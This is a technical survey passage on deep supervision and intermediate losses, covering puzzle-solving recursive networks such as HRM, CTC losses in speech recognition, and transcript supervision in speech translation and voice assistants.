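DETR-style object detectors, which are based on transformers, also refine their output in steps. They pass a fixed set of candidate objects through a stack of decoder layers, and training applies the detection loss after every layer. In the original design, each layer passes only the candidates' hidden states to the next, so the intermediate boxes come from side heads. Some later versions also pass on the predicted boxes, which the next layer corrects.

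Other detectors keep side heads for practical reasons. Lee and colleagues describe NAS-FPN, which has a complete set of output heads after each of its repeated modules, so a user short of time can stop early and use the detections available then. They also cite YOLOv7 as evidence that deep supervision can significantly improve accuracy even in networks that already train well. YOLOv7 builds labels for its auxiliary heads from the final head's predictions, and makes these labels coarser than those for the final head.

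In medical segmentation, a network assigns every pixel of a scan to a structure such as the liver. These networks usually process the scan at several resolutions, and a loss at each one trains even the coarse features to separate the structures. Deep supervision improved liver and lung nodule segmentation in UNet++, a widely used design from 2018, and Lee and colleagues call the improvement marked.

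### Small networks that solve puzzles in steps

Since 2025, deep supervision has become prominent again in small networks that solve puzzles on grids. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such network, HRM, with 27 million parameters. Trained from scratch on about 1,000 examples, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Trained separately on about 3.8 million puzzles, it solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus.

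HRM has two transformer modules that run repeatedly. The low-level module updates its hidden state several times, then the high-level module updates its own state once, and the cycle repeats. A fixed number of cycles makes up a segment, at the end of which an output head reads the high-level state and predicts the complete solution. The next segment starts from the hidden states where the last one stopped, for up to 16 segments. In training, segment m works as follows:

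(z_m, ŷ_m) = HRM(sg(z_{m−1}), x)

L_m = ℓ(ŷ_m, y)

Here x is the puzzle, y its solution, ŷ_m the prediction and z_m the pair of hidden states. The function sg ("stop gradient") returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back through it. After each segment, the optimiser updates the weights using L_m, and a small extra loss trains the network to decide when to stop.

Unlike the pose networks, HRM uses the same weights for every segment, and the gradient from a later segment's loss doesn't flow back into earlier segments. Each segment therefore learns to get as close as it can to the full solution from whatever state it receives, and isn't trained to produce a state that helps later segments. Stopping the gradient also saves memory, because training never has to store more than one segment. In this respect HRM resembles networks in which each layer trains on its own loss.

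Wang and colleagues write that HRM works "without explicit supervision of the intermediate process". They mean that nobody labels individual reasoning steps, such as which Sudoku cell to fill next. They still train every segment against the final solution. They say this deep supervision gives the high-level module more frequent feedback and regularises the network, but they attribute HRM's success mainly to its two-level design. In support, they report that HRM scored more than twice as high as an ordinary transformer on ARC-AGI-1, but that comparison changed the architecture and added the variable number of segments at the same time.

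ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the effects of HRM's architecture and training procedure separately. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and about 41% on public ones. When the team put an ordinary transformer of the same size into HRM's training procedure, it came within about five points of HRM without any tuning. The number of segments mattered far more. Going from one to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

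Most of this benefit arose in training. A network that ARC Prize trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Adding segments at test time had a smaller effect. The later segments worked partly like GoogLeNet's side heads, which improved the network during training and were removed before testing. Each additional segment adds both a loss and more computation, so these experiments show the value of supervised refinement as a whole. They don't measure how well the same number of segments would do with a loss only at the end.

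Simpler successors have kept this training procedure. The Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. With only 7 million parameters, it reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave the paper its top award for 2025 and attributed the scores to "deep supervised refinement". *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same procedure but replaces the learned stopping rule with a random one during training. *Random Recursive Models* (2026), which reuses its layers more flexibly, also stops the gradient between supervised steps. It reports that deep supervision made training easier on hard Sudokus and ARC-AGI-1 and "seems to be a main driver of performance".

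Other parts of the procedure also contribute to the ARC-AGI scores. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that 10.75 points of the Tiny Recursive Model's score came from solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and taking a vote among the answers. The network also receives an identifier for each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when the identifier was blank or random. HRM also depends on identifiers, and ARC Prize points out that it can only attempt puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data. Its refinement steps therefore apply a rule already stored in the weights rather than working out a new one from the examples.

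The later paper *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) supports the view that repetition matters more than hierarchy. It compared the published HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. A transformer that made a single pass got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. Two repeated transformers with only one hidden state improved over 16 steps much as HRM did, and one of them solved slightly more puzzles. In HRM, freezing the high-level state near the start reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while freezing it halfway through made little difference. In mazes, the solution was largely complete after the first step, although training had applied a loss to every step.

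Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM uses the information that simple classifiers can read from its hidden states. These classifiers could tell with about 90% accuracy whether a Sudoku row broke the rules or a maze path was valid. But removing the directions in the hidden state that the classifiers relied on worsened the solutions no more than removing random directions.

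## How do CTC losses guide end-to-end speech recognisers?

Deep supervision lost some of its value in image classifiers once other techniques had dealt with vanishing gradients. In speech recognition, it still brought large gains in 2021, even in networks that already had residual connections. Most of this work uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss for training on transcripts that aren't aligned with the audio. A recogniser receives audio as a long series of short slices called frames, and the training transcript gives the letters in order without showing which frames contain which letter.

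### How CTC works

Graves and colleagues (2006) introduced the method in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. At every frame, the network outputs a probability for each symbol and for an extra one, the blank, which means that no new letter starts here. Choosing one symbol per frame gives an alignment. A collapsing rule turns the alignment into text by merging adjacent repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. If "–" is the blank, the alignment "hhe–l–lo" becomes "hello". Without the blank between them, the two l's would merge, giving "helo".

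Many alignments collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

P(y|x) = Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t|x)

Here x is the audio, y is the correct transcript, and the sum runs over every alignment π that collapses to y. The product multiplies the probabilities of π's symbols across all frames t. The loss is −ln P(y|x).

Suppose the vocabulary contains only a and b, the recording has three frames, and the transcript is "ab". Five alignments collapse to it: aab, abb, –ab, a–b and ab–, where – is the blank. If the untrained network gives a, b and the blank a probability of 1/3 each at every frame, each alignment has a probability of 1/27. The transcript's probability is therefore 5/27, and the loss is about 1.69.

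Training on this loss produces an alignment that nobody labelled. Four of the five alignments have an a in the first frame, and one has a blank there. Since all five are equally likely at first, the gradient pushes the first frame's probability of a from 1/3 towards 4/5, that of the blank towards 1/5, and that of b towards zero. In the last frame, it pushes the probability of b towards 4/5. Suppose the network eventually gives a probability of 0.8 to a in the first frame, blank in the second and b in the third, and 0.1 to each alternative. The probabilities of the five alignments then add up to 0.656, of which a–b accounts for 0.512.

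Real recordings have too many alignments to list. A transcript of ten letters with no double letters has about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ alignments in 50 frames. The forward-backward algorithm moves through the frames and keeps, for each position in the transcript, the total probability of all partial alignments that have reached it. In the untrained example, the total after the third frame is 4/27 for alignments that end in b and 1/27 for those that end in a blank after b, which again add up to 5/27. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows only with the number of frames times the length of the transcript.

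The product in the formula assumes conditional independence: given the audio, the symbol at one frame does not depend on the symbols at the others. This lets the network output all frames at once, which makes CTC fast, but it also causes errors. Suppose the audio fits "their" and "there" equally well, and the network gives equal probability to i and r as the fourth letter and to r and e as the fifth. Because CTC treats these choices as independent, half of the probability goes to "theie" and "therr".

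### A CTC loss beside an attention decoder

Many recognisers avoid this assumption by using an attention-based decoder. An encoder turns the frames into hidden states, and the decoder produces the transcript one character at a time. For each new character, it uses the characters produced so far and a weighted average of the hidden states, in which the attention weights determine which frames count most. Nothing forces the largest weights to move through the recording from start to finish, and in noisy or long recordings they can fall on the wrong frames.

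Kim, Hori and Watanabe (2016), in *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning*, added a CTC head to the encoder and trained the whole network on

L = λL_CTC + (1 − λ)L_attention

Every alignment in the CTC sum keeps the letters in the order of the transcript. For the transcript "ab", an alignment with b before a contributes nothing, however probable it is. To lower the loss, the encoder therefore has to produce evidence for the letters in that order. This affects the attention weights only indirectly, by giving the decoder hidden states in which a left-to-right path is easier to find. Kim and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one noisy sentence. The weights followed a left-to-right path by the fifth pass over the training data with the CTC loss, but still did not by the ninth without it.

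The character error rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the correct transcript. Kim and colleagues measured it on recordings of sentences from the Wall Street Journal and on speech recorded with a tablet in noisy places such as cafés and buses:

| Training data | CTC alone | Attention alone | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 80 hours | 8.97% | 8.17% | 7.36% | 8.31% | 8.45% |
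| Wall Street Journal, 15 hours | 20.34% | 17.01% | 14.53% | 16.24% | 21.30% |
| Noisy places, 18 hours | 48.79% | 47.58% | 44.99% | 46.49% | 48.34% |

The smallest weight worked best each time. With 15 hours of data, a weight of 0.8 made the network worse than either method alone. The approach was meant to repair alignments in noise, but compared with attention alone it removed only 5% of the errors in noisy speech and 10% to 15% in clean speech. Better alignment in noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest that CTC may also improve generalisation, but they left testing this to later experiments.

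In that design, the CTC head affected only training. Hori, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, also used it at run time. Their recogniser uses a beam search that keeps the 20 best partial transcripts at each step. It scores each one by λ log p_CTC + (1 − λ) log p_attention, where p_CTC is the total probability of all transcripts that begin with the partial one. A partial transcript that skips part of the recording gets a low CTC score, even though the attention decoder can score it highly because it reads fluently.

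On Mandarin telephone conversations, a model using attention alone had a character error rate of 37.8%. Joint training with CTC reduced it to 36.6%, and adding joint decoding reduced it to 33.9%. On one set of Japanese lectures, the corresponding rates were 11.4%, 10.5% and 10.0%. In joint decoding, the CTC output is still a side head, because the decoder's layers never receive its prediction. But removing it would change the transcript, because the search uses its scores.

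### Intermediate losses and fed-back predictions

A CTC head can also read a hidden layer halfway up the encoder. Lee and Watanabe (2021), in *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers without an attention decoder on

L = (1 − w)L_final + wL_middle

with w = 0.3. Both terms are CTC losses with the same transcript as their target, so this is deep supervision. The recogniser ignores the middle head's prediction after training.

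On the Wall Street Journal recordings, adding the extra loss reduced the word error rate of a 12-layer transformer from 16.5% to 13.6%. A 48-layer transformer without the loss had an error rate of 13.8%. Even a six-layer network improved, from 21.1% to 18.3%. A shorter path for the gradient probably doesn't explain all of this, since six layers are not many and residual connections already carried the gradient to the lower layers. The gain was smaller on the Mandarin dataset AISHELL-1, where the 12-layer network's character error rate fell from 6.3% to 6.2%.

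Lee and Watanabe regard the loss as a regulariser. They started from stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers during training. It rarely skips all the upper layers at once, so the lower layers can still depend on those that remain. The middle loss instead trains the lower half of the network to recognise speech by itself. Combining the two methods gave the best results in most tests. Applying the final and middle losses together at each training step also helped. The 12-layer network's error was 13.6% with both losses, but 15.0% when each step used only one, chosen at random so that the average loss stayed the same.

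Nozaki and Komatsu (2021), in *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR*, then passed the intermediate predictions on to later layers. Later papers call this method self-conditioned CTC. Let X_l be the hidden state after layer l, and let Z_l be the probabilities that the CTC head computes from it, one set per frame. The input to the next layer is

LayerNorm(X_l) + WZ_l

where LayerNorm rescales the hidden state and W is a learned matrix that converts the probabilities into a vector of the same size. This added term turns a side head into a fed-back prediction. Without it, the network is the same as intermediate CTC. The hidden state X_l still passes upwards as well, so the intermediate transcript is not a bottleneck.

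Nozaki and Komatsu used 18 layers, with CTC heads after layers 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Mandarin. Its last column shows results for an ordinary attention-based recogniser with beam search.

| Test data | CTC | Intermediate CTC | Self-conditioned CTC | Attention decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 14.9% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
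| TED talks | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Mandarin (AISHELL-1) | 6.2% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

On the TED talks, self-conditioned CTC was more than 130 times as fast as the attention-based recogniser. Adding more side heads brought little or no improvement when their predictions were not fed back into the network, but kept reducing the error when they were. This suggests that the later layers benefit from the predictions themselves and not just from the extra losses.

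Nozaki and Komatsu point out that the final outputs are still conditionally independent given the audio. But if an intermediate prediction favours i as the fourth letter of "their", later layers can use this to compute the fifth and settle on one spelling. In one recording, the word "stabilized" came out as "stable i" at layer 6, "stbize" at layer 12, "stbilized" at layer 15 and "stabilized" at layer 18.

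This gradual correction resembles the repeated refinement in puzzle-solving networks, and layers can share weights here too. *Non-autoregressive ASR with Self-conditioned Folded Encoders* (Komatsu, 2022) describes a network with three ordinary layers followed by a block of three layers that runs six times, with a CTC loss after each run. The network had 38% as many parameters as a self-conditioned network with 18 separate layers. Its word error rate was 7.5%, against 7.3% for the larger network, on the clearer test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. Running the block more times at test time than in training made the results worse.

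Komatsu's comparison also shows that how much the losses help depends on the encoder. With Conformers, which combine transformer layers with convolutions, intermediate losses reduced the error on the TED talks only from 8.8% to 8.7%, and feeding the predictions back reduced it to 8.2%.

### Different targets at different depths

The intermediate target can differ from the final transcript. In *InterMPL*, Higuchi, Ogawa and colleagues (2022) compared identical targets with a hierarchy of word pieces, whose vocabulary grew from 256 pieces at layer 6 to 1,024 at layer 12 and 4,096 at layer 18, so the lower layers predicted shorter units. With 100 hours of LibriSpeech training data, the error on the harder test recordings was 23.1% for plain CTC, 21.3% for self-conditioned CTC with identical targets, and 20.4% with the hierarchy. With all 960 hours, the figures were 8.8%, 7.8% and 7.7%, so the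 hierarchy had almost no advantage over identical targets. *Alternate Intermediate Conditioning with Syllable-level and Character-level Targets for Japanese ASR* (2022) alternates between syllable and character targets.

A multilingual recogniser can be trained to predict the language before the text. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 102 languages, with 7 to 10 hours of speech each, in *Improving Massively Multilingual ASR with Auxiliary CTC Objectives*. They worried that early transcripts would be too unreliable to pass on to later layers, so they trained layer 3 to predict only the language and later layers to predict the text. With a transformer encoder, the character error rate was 13.9% without intermediate losses, 13.7% when every intermediate head predicted transcripts, and 13.3% when the language was predicted first.

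Passing on a language prediction may also pass on its mistakes. When the team made the same change in a Conformer, the average error fell from 10.4% to 10.1%, but the network correctly identified the language of 75.9% of Swedish recordings, down from 95.3%. The character error rate for Swedish rose from 11.7% to 15.7%.

### Editing the intermediate transcript

Researchers can intervene on a recogniser by changing a fed-back transcript at run time and observing the effect on the final one. Komatsu, Fujita and colleagues (2022) did this in *Better Intermediates Improve CTC Inference*, with a recogniser trained on all of LibriSpeech. Their version of self-conditioned CTC feeds back only the most likely symbol at each frame, which discards any extra information in the exact probabilities. The error still stayed at 3.06% on the clearer recordings and went from 7.91% to 7.83% on the harder ones.

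They then improved the intermediate predictions with a beam search and a separate language model. Without any search on the final output, error rates fell to 2.98% and 7.07%. Replacing the predictions with the correct transcript reduced the rates to 2.49% and 5.42%. The later layers clearly respond to the text they receive, but they don't simply copy it, because even the correct transcript removed only 19% and 31% of the errors. The hidden state passes alongside the corrected text and still seems to influence the output considerably.

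An experiment in *InterAug* (Nakagome, Komatsu and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that the hidden state matters more than the fed-back predictions. During training, *InterAug* blanked out random stretches of time in one or the other. Blanking the predictions slightly lowered the error on harder recordings, from 21.3% to 20.9%, while blanking the hidden states raised it to 26.2%. This shows which missing information the network can learn to cope with, so it is only indirect evidence about a network trained in the usual way. Replacing some predicted symbols with plausible wrong ones during training helped most, lowering the error to 20.3%, probably because the later layers learned to correct such mistakes.

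Editing the predictions also has a practical use: recovering names and technical terms that were missing from the training data. Nakagome and Hentschel (2024), in *InterBiasing*, start with a list of such words and a self-conditioned recogniser for Japanese. The method has four steps:

1. A speech synthesiser reads the listed words aloud, and the recogniser's intermediate heads transcribe them. The resulting mistakes go into a table.
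2. When one of these mistakes appears in an intermediate prediction for a real recording, the program replaces it with the listed word.
3. It aligns the corrected text with the frames and mixes it with the original probabilities, giving the correction a weight of 0.9.
4. It adds the result to the hidden state, and the remaining layers run as usual.

They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the recogniser finds most occurrences of the listed words and rarely reports one that wasn't spoken. On a set of Japanese lectures, the score for unseen words rose from 6.2 to 27.4, while the overall character error rate went from 3.4% to 3.5%. The edits raised the score from 29.3 to 62.4 when combined with a beam search that favours the listed words. That test had only 23 unseen words, and the gains on three other test sets were much smaller.

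Nakagome and Hentschel also tried ordinary search and replace, applying the same table of mistakes to the finished transcripts. On recordings of Japanese TED talks, this often replaced correct words, and the score for listed words that had occurred in training fell from 85.3 to 19.4. With the intermediate edits, it was 85.9. The layers above the edit still receive the hidden state, so they can reject an inserted word that doesn't fit the audio. This makes the method safer than search and replace, but it also means that the edited transcript doesn't determine the output by itself.

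Their later version, *WCTC-Biasing* (Nakagome and Hentschel, 2025), doesn't need a speech synthesiser. It searches for each listed word in the intermediate probabilities, using a form of CTC in which a wildcard matches everything before and after the word without penalty. It can therefore detect a word that is not in the most likely transcript. In one recording about the statue of the faithful dog Hachikō, the recogniser wrote the dog's title and name with wrong but similar-sounding characters, but the wildcard search found the right word in an intermediate layer. On the TED talks, adding the method to a search that favours listed words raised the score for unseen words from 27.7 to 35.6, and the overall error remained 15.9%.

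### CTC losses in 2025 and 2026

Recent research systems still use these methods, often in combination. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes Arabic recognisers built on Gemma 4's speech encoder, whose original weights stay frozen. One version adds small trainable adapters, an attention decoder, self-conditioned CTC and joint CTC-attention search, all of which the paper calls "established components".

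In other systems, CTC is the main loss. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) reverses the roles in the 2016 design. Its encoder trains with CTC, and some versions add an attention decoder that provides an auxiliary loss during training and is then discarded. *Pandemonium* (2026) switches Parakeet, a released recogniser, to CTC for further training because Parakeet's original loss scores every combination of frame and output token, which takes too much memory for long recordings. After this training, transcribing with CTC was much faster than with the original method but slightly less accurate.

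Intermediate CTC losses don't always help. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) tested them in a language model that corrects a recogniser's transcripts. Adding CTC losses at layers 6, 12 and 24 of the model's encoder made the results slightly worse and increased training time from 133 to 160 hours. An alignment loss may have little to add here because the model's input is already text.

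## What does transcript supervision do in speech translation and understanding?

In a speech recogniser, an intermediate CTC loss has the same target as the final output, or a closely related one. In speech translation, the transcript is in a different language from the output, and in a voice assistant it is only a step towards working out what the user wants. How much transcript supervision helps in these two tasks depends on the data available and on what the later layers receive.

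### Four designs for speech translation

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech* (Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues, 2017) uses BLEU to compare three systems on Spanish telephone calls: a cascade, a direct model, and a direct model with a transcription side head. The third has one encoder and two decoders, one for the Spanish transcript and one for the English translation. Three quarters of its training steps were for translation and the rest for transcription.

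On calls between strangers, the cascade scored 45.5, the direct model 47.3, and the direct model with the side head 48.7. On calls that were often between relatives, where recognition was much worse, the cascade and the direct model both scored 16.6, and adding the side head raised the direct model's score to 17.4. The side head can only have helped through the layers that both decoders share. On development data, the model scored 46.2 when the two tasks shared the whole encoder and 44.2 when they shared only its lower part.

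Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation*, added two designs in which the translator receives something from the transcriber. In the two-stage model, a first decoder writes the transcript one character at a time, and a second decoder reads the first one's hidden states, which let gradients through. Each state depends on the previous state and the last character written:

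s_i = LSTM(y_{i−1}, s_{i−1})

Here y_{i−1} is the character, s_i is the new state, and LSTM is a type of recurrent layer. Apart from the starting state, which comes from the audio encoder, the sequence of states depends only on the characters. A wrong character therefore affects all the states after it, and these pass the error on to the translator.

The attention-passing model sends the translator something else. To choose each character, the first decoder also computes a context vector, a weighted average of the audio encoder's hidden states:

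c_i = Σ_j α_ij e_j

where e_j is the hidden state for the j-th slice of audio and α_ij is the attention weight on it. The translator receives only these context vectors. They are summaries of the audio, one per transcript character and in the same order, and they do not include the decoder's choice of character.

If the first decoder transcribes "niece" as "knees", it probably still attends to the same fraction of a second of audio, so the context vectors hardly change. Sperber and colleagues checked this assumption on 100 test recordings and found that the attention weights were consistently very similar whether the model generated its own transcript or was forced to generate the correct one. During training, they also blanked the decoder state half the time when the model predicted a character, so that the context vectors had to contain enough information by themselves.

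A final variant also passes on the decoder states, again with random blanking, and adds a small loss that makes the translator's inputs resemble those it receives when training on text. The table shows BLEU scores on the calls between strangers. For the last two columns, Sperber and colleagues replaced the first decoder's transcript with the correct one or added random errors to it at a rate of 10%.

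| Design | Own transcript | Correct transcript | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 32.5 | 58.2 | 25.7 |
| Two-stage | 34.4 | 56.6 | 28.8 |
| Attention-passing | 35.3 | 40.7 | 32.0 |
| Attention-passing plus decoder states | 36.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

The direct model, also trained with side tasks, scored 35.3 and has no transcript to change. The added errors lowered the attention-passing model's score by about three points, half as much as the cascade's. That model also gained little from a correct transcript, which could only improve its attention weights. A user who corrected the displayed transcript would therefore often see little change in the translation.

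### Data efficiency against error propagation

The direct model's advantage over the cascade depended on the amount of data:

| Training sentences | Cascade | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| 69,000 | 26.5 | 24.7 |
| 35,000 | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| 14,000 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

To imitate the usual scarcity of translated speech, Sperber and colleagues gave the direct model only 35,000 examples of it, but all the transcripts and text translations for its side tasks. The model scored 23.4, about nine points below a cascade trained on the same transcripts and text translations but no translated speech. Each side task trains only about half of the direct model's parameters, and the final translator doesn't use the other parts it trains. In the two-stage design, the final system uses every layer that learns from transcripts or translated text.

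When translated speech was scarce, both designs that pass on decoder states did much better than the direct model, and the attention-passing model without those states fell in between. Adding 61 million sentence pairs from film subtitles to the full data improved the direct model by a little over one point, and the cascade, the two-stage model and the best attention-passing variant by more than two points each. Closer access to the transcript thus helped the translator benefit from extra text data, but also exposed it to transcription errors.

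How much this trade-off matters depends on how often the recogniser is wrong. Correct transcripts raised the scores of three of the four designs by more than 20 points, so recognition was very poor by today's standards. Sperber and colleagues also could not reproduce the results of Weiss and colleagues, whose direct model had scored 12 points higher on the same test set. With a modern recogniser, resistance to errors probably matters less and the ability to learn from text relatively more.

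*Textual Supervision for Visually Grounded Spoken Language Understanding* (Higy, Elliott and Chrupała, 2020) found a similar result in a task where the final output is not text. Given a spoken caption, the system has to find the matching photograph among a thousand. A pipeline that transcribed the caption first did better than a model with a transcription side head, and put the right photograph in its top ten 64% of the time. The side head was competitive only when there were very few transcripts. But when the intermediate text was a Japanese translation of the English caption, the model with the side head did better. A translation is harder to produce from speech than a transcript, and the pipeline has only the intermediate text to work from, even when that text is bad.

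### Neural interfaces in voice assistants

A voice assistant has to turn "set an alarm for six a.m." into an intent (set a notification) and slots (such as the time). The usual cascade passes the recogniser's best transcript to a language-understanding module. *Speech To Semantics* (Rao, Raju and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) replaces this text interface with a neural one. It uses a fed-back prediction, in which the understanding module receives each word piece along with the recogniser's last hidden state, which can also contain information about what else the word might have been.

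The team first trained the recogniser, then froze it and trained the understanding module, and finally trained both on the sum of their losses. Amazon reported results only as changes relative to the text cascade. Each wrong, missing or extra slot counts as a semantic error, as does a wrong intent.

| System | Word errors | Semantic errors | Intent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 intents, frozen recogniser | 0% | −8.2% | −9.4% |
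| 13 intents, joint training | −6.6% | −11.7% | −3.3% |
| 18 intents, joint training | −3.8% | −2.7% | −6.6% |

The first row shows the effect of the neural interface alone, because the recogniser was the same as in the cascade. Joint training then improved transcription and slot filling, but lost about two thirds of the gain in intent classification. The paper doesn't explain this loss. A network that predicted intent directly from audio, without any transcript, made 50% more intent errors than the text cascade, although it was much smaller.

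Some word errors matter more than others. Mishearing "six" spoils the alarm, while mishearing "an" does no harm. Rao, Dheram and colleagues (2021), in *Do As I Mean, Not As I Say*, trained the whole system to reduce the errors that affect meaning. An error count has no useful gradient, so they used the expected count over the system's most likely outputs:

E = Σ_c p(c) M(c)

where p(c) is the probability of output c, rescaled so that the listed outputs add up to 1, and M(c) is its error count. If "six" has a probability of 0.4 and no errors, and "sick" has a probability of 0.6 and one error, the expected count is 0.6. Training lowers it by shifting probability to "six". One version of this method reduced word errors by 5.5% and semantic errors by 5.9%. A text cascade whose recogniser trained to minimise word errors had a slightly better transcript, with 6.2% fewer word errors, but only 1.1%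 fewer semantic errors.

The same method can improve a recogniser without new transcripts. The team trained on recordings labelled only for intents and slots, and used the recogniser's own best transcript as a stand-in target to preserve its ability to transcribe. Word errors fell by 2.2% on the data with 18 intents. The final labels supervised the intermediate output, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

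A neural interface is not always better than text. *On joint training with interfaces for spoken language understanding* (Raju, Rao and colleagues, 2021) compared several interfaces on SLURP, a public set of 58 hours of spoken commands. With an understanding module trained from scratch, intent accuracy was 78.0% when the modules were trained separately and connected by text. It rose to 79.5% with joint training and an interface that also let the understanding module attend to the audio encoder. But a plain text interface to BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, reached 82.0% without joint training and 82.5% with it. Joint training also cut the word error rate from 16.9% to 15.2%.

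In these experiments, the interfaces that passed on hidden states could not use BERT, because BERT takes words as input. A readable intermediate output made it possible to use what other systems had learned from text, as with the subtitle data in speech translation. Pretraining made much less difference on Amazon's own 19,000 hours of commands.

Later systems also keep the transcript as probabilities instead of fixed text. Sunder and Fosler-Lussier (2025), in *Improving Transducer-Based Spoken Language Understanding with Self-Conditioned CTC and Knowledge Transfer*, fed the probabilities from intermediate CTC transcripts to the layers that predict intents and slots. This improved slot prediction significantly but hardly changed intent prediction, perhaps because a slot such as "six a.m." depends on exact words, while an intent depends on the whole sentence.

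### Writing a transcript while the audio stays available

A speech language model can write a transcript and then a translation in one response, with the recording still in its context. This method is often called chain-of-thought translation. For audio x, transcript t and translation y, the model's probability is

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | t, x)

In a cascade, the last factor is p(y | t), so the translator receives only the transcript. Conditioning on the speech x as well should let it correct errors in the transcript and use intonation. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Speech Translation* (2024) reported that a model given both the speech and the transcript scored up to 2.5 BLEU points higher than a cascade. *Kraken* (2026) extends the sequence to spoken output by writing the transcript and the translation, then generating speech in the target language, with access to the original recording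 at every step.

*Listening or Reading?* tested how much the translation step actually uses the recording. The team started from a language model for translation with 7 billion parameters and taught it to read speech as a sequence of 500 kinds of sound unit. The same model can also run as a cascade, by translating its own transcript without access to the audio. Comparing these two modes shows what the audio adds, because the weights are identical. The team trained three versions to translate English into six languages:

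- **Base:** every example of speech translation has a correct transcript followed by the translation.
- **Dual:** three quarters of these examples omit the transcript, so the model has to translate directly from the audio.
- **Noisy:** a quarter of the training examples have a transcript in which an unrelated phrase replaces some of the words. The transcript's loss doesn't count in these examples, so the model does not learn to write such errors.

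The first test measured attribution, the share of the model's computation that comes from each part of its input. Value Zeroing blanks what a token passes on through attention and measures how much the result changes. The shares for speech, transcript and earlier words of the translation add up to almost 1. Speech accounted for 0.023 in the base version, 0.035 in the dual version and 0.051 in the noisy version, so the model depended mainly on text even after training with noisy transcripts.

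Attribution alone can't settle the question. While a model of this kind processes the transcript, its hidden states at the transcript's positions can absorb information from the recording. The translation could then use the audio through those states, and attribution would misclassify this as use of the transcript.

The second test avoids this problem by changing the transcript and measuring the effect on the translation. In one example, "The crust is about 70 km thick" became "The sun shines about 70 km thick", which is still fluent but no longer matches the recording. The team replaced between 2.5% and 30% of the words this way. In the base version, translation quality fell almost as fast with the audio as without it. The dual version was slightly more robust, and the noisy version lost very little quality even when 30% of the words were wrong. However, the noisy version was trained on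 the same type of corruption, so it might do less well on the errors that real recognisers make.

The third test used ContraProST, a benchmark introduced in *Speech is More Than Words* (2024). Each item is an English sentence with two possible meanings, spoken in two ways that require different translations. GPT-4 wrote the sentences and translations, and a speech synthesiser read the sentences aloud. A model succeeds on an item only if each of its two translations is closer to the right reference than to the wrong one. A system that translates both recordings identically can score only through ties, which count as half. The table gives the average for German and Spanish, along with translation quality on ordinary recordings, estimated by the automatic measure xCOMET.

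| Version | Intonation, no audio | Intonation, with audio | Quality, no audio | Quality, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.3% | 16.6% | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Dual | 15.4% | 16.7% | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Noisy | 15.4% | 17.7% | 87.5 | 87.8 |

Access to the audio added 1.3 percentage points to the base version's intonation score and 2.2 to the noisy version's. All the scores were very low, and general quality was almost the same with and without audio. All three tests indicate that the base version behaves nearly like a cascade, relying almost exclusively on the transcript. That is a weakness for translation, but it makes the transcript a fairly faithful intermediate output, because the translation follows the transcript even where it is wrong. Training with noisy transcripts makes the translation more robust but makes the transcript a less complete account of what the translation depends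 on.

### Why the audio goes unused

One possible reason is that the intonation never reaches the language model. Much of it may already be lost when speech is converted into sound units of only 500 kinds, at 25 per second. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for this kind of loss in four other audio language models. They used recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different intonation or emotion, such as a question and a statement. In most combinations of model and task, the right category could be decoded from the late layers, but the answers only partly reflected it. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, answered "statement" for every recording, although a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions from statements using its hidden states.

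Peng and Nuchged then pushed the hidden state towards one category and continued the computation. The answers shifted in the expected direction in all 18 cases, so the later layers can respond to this information even though they normally make little use of it. Strong pushes also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, so this is not a ready-made fix. The models classified speech rather than translating it, but the results make lost audio information a less likely general explanation.

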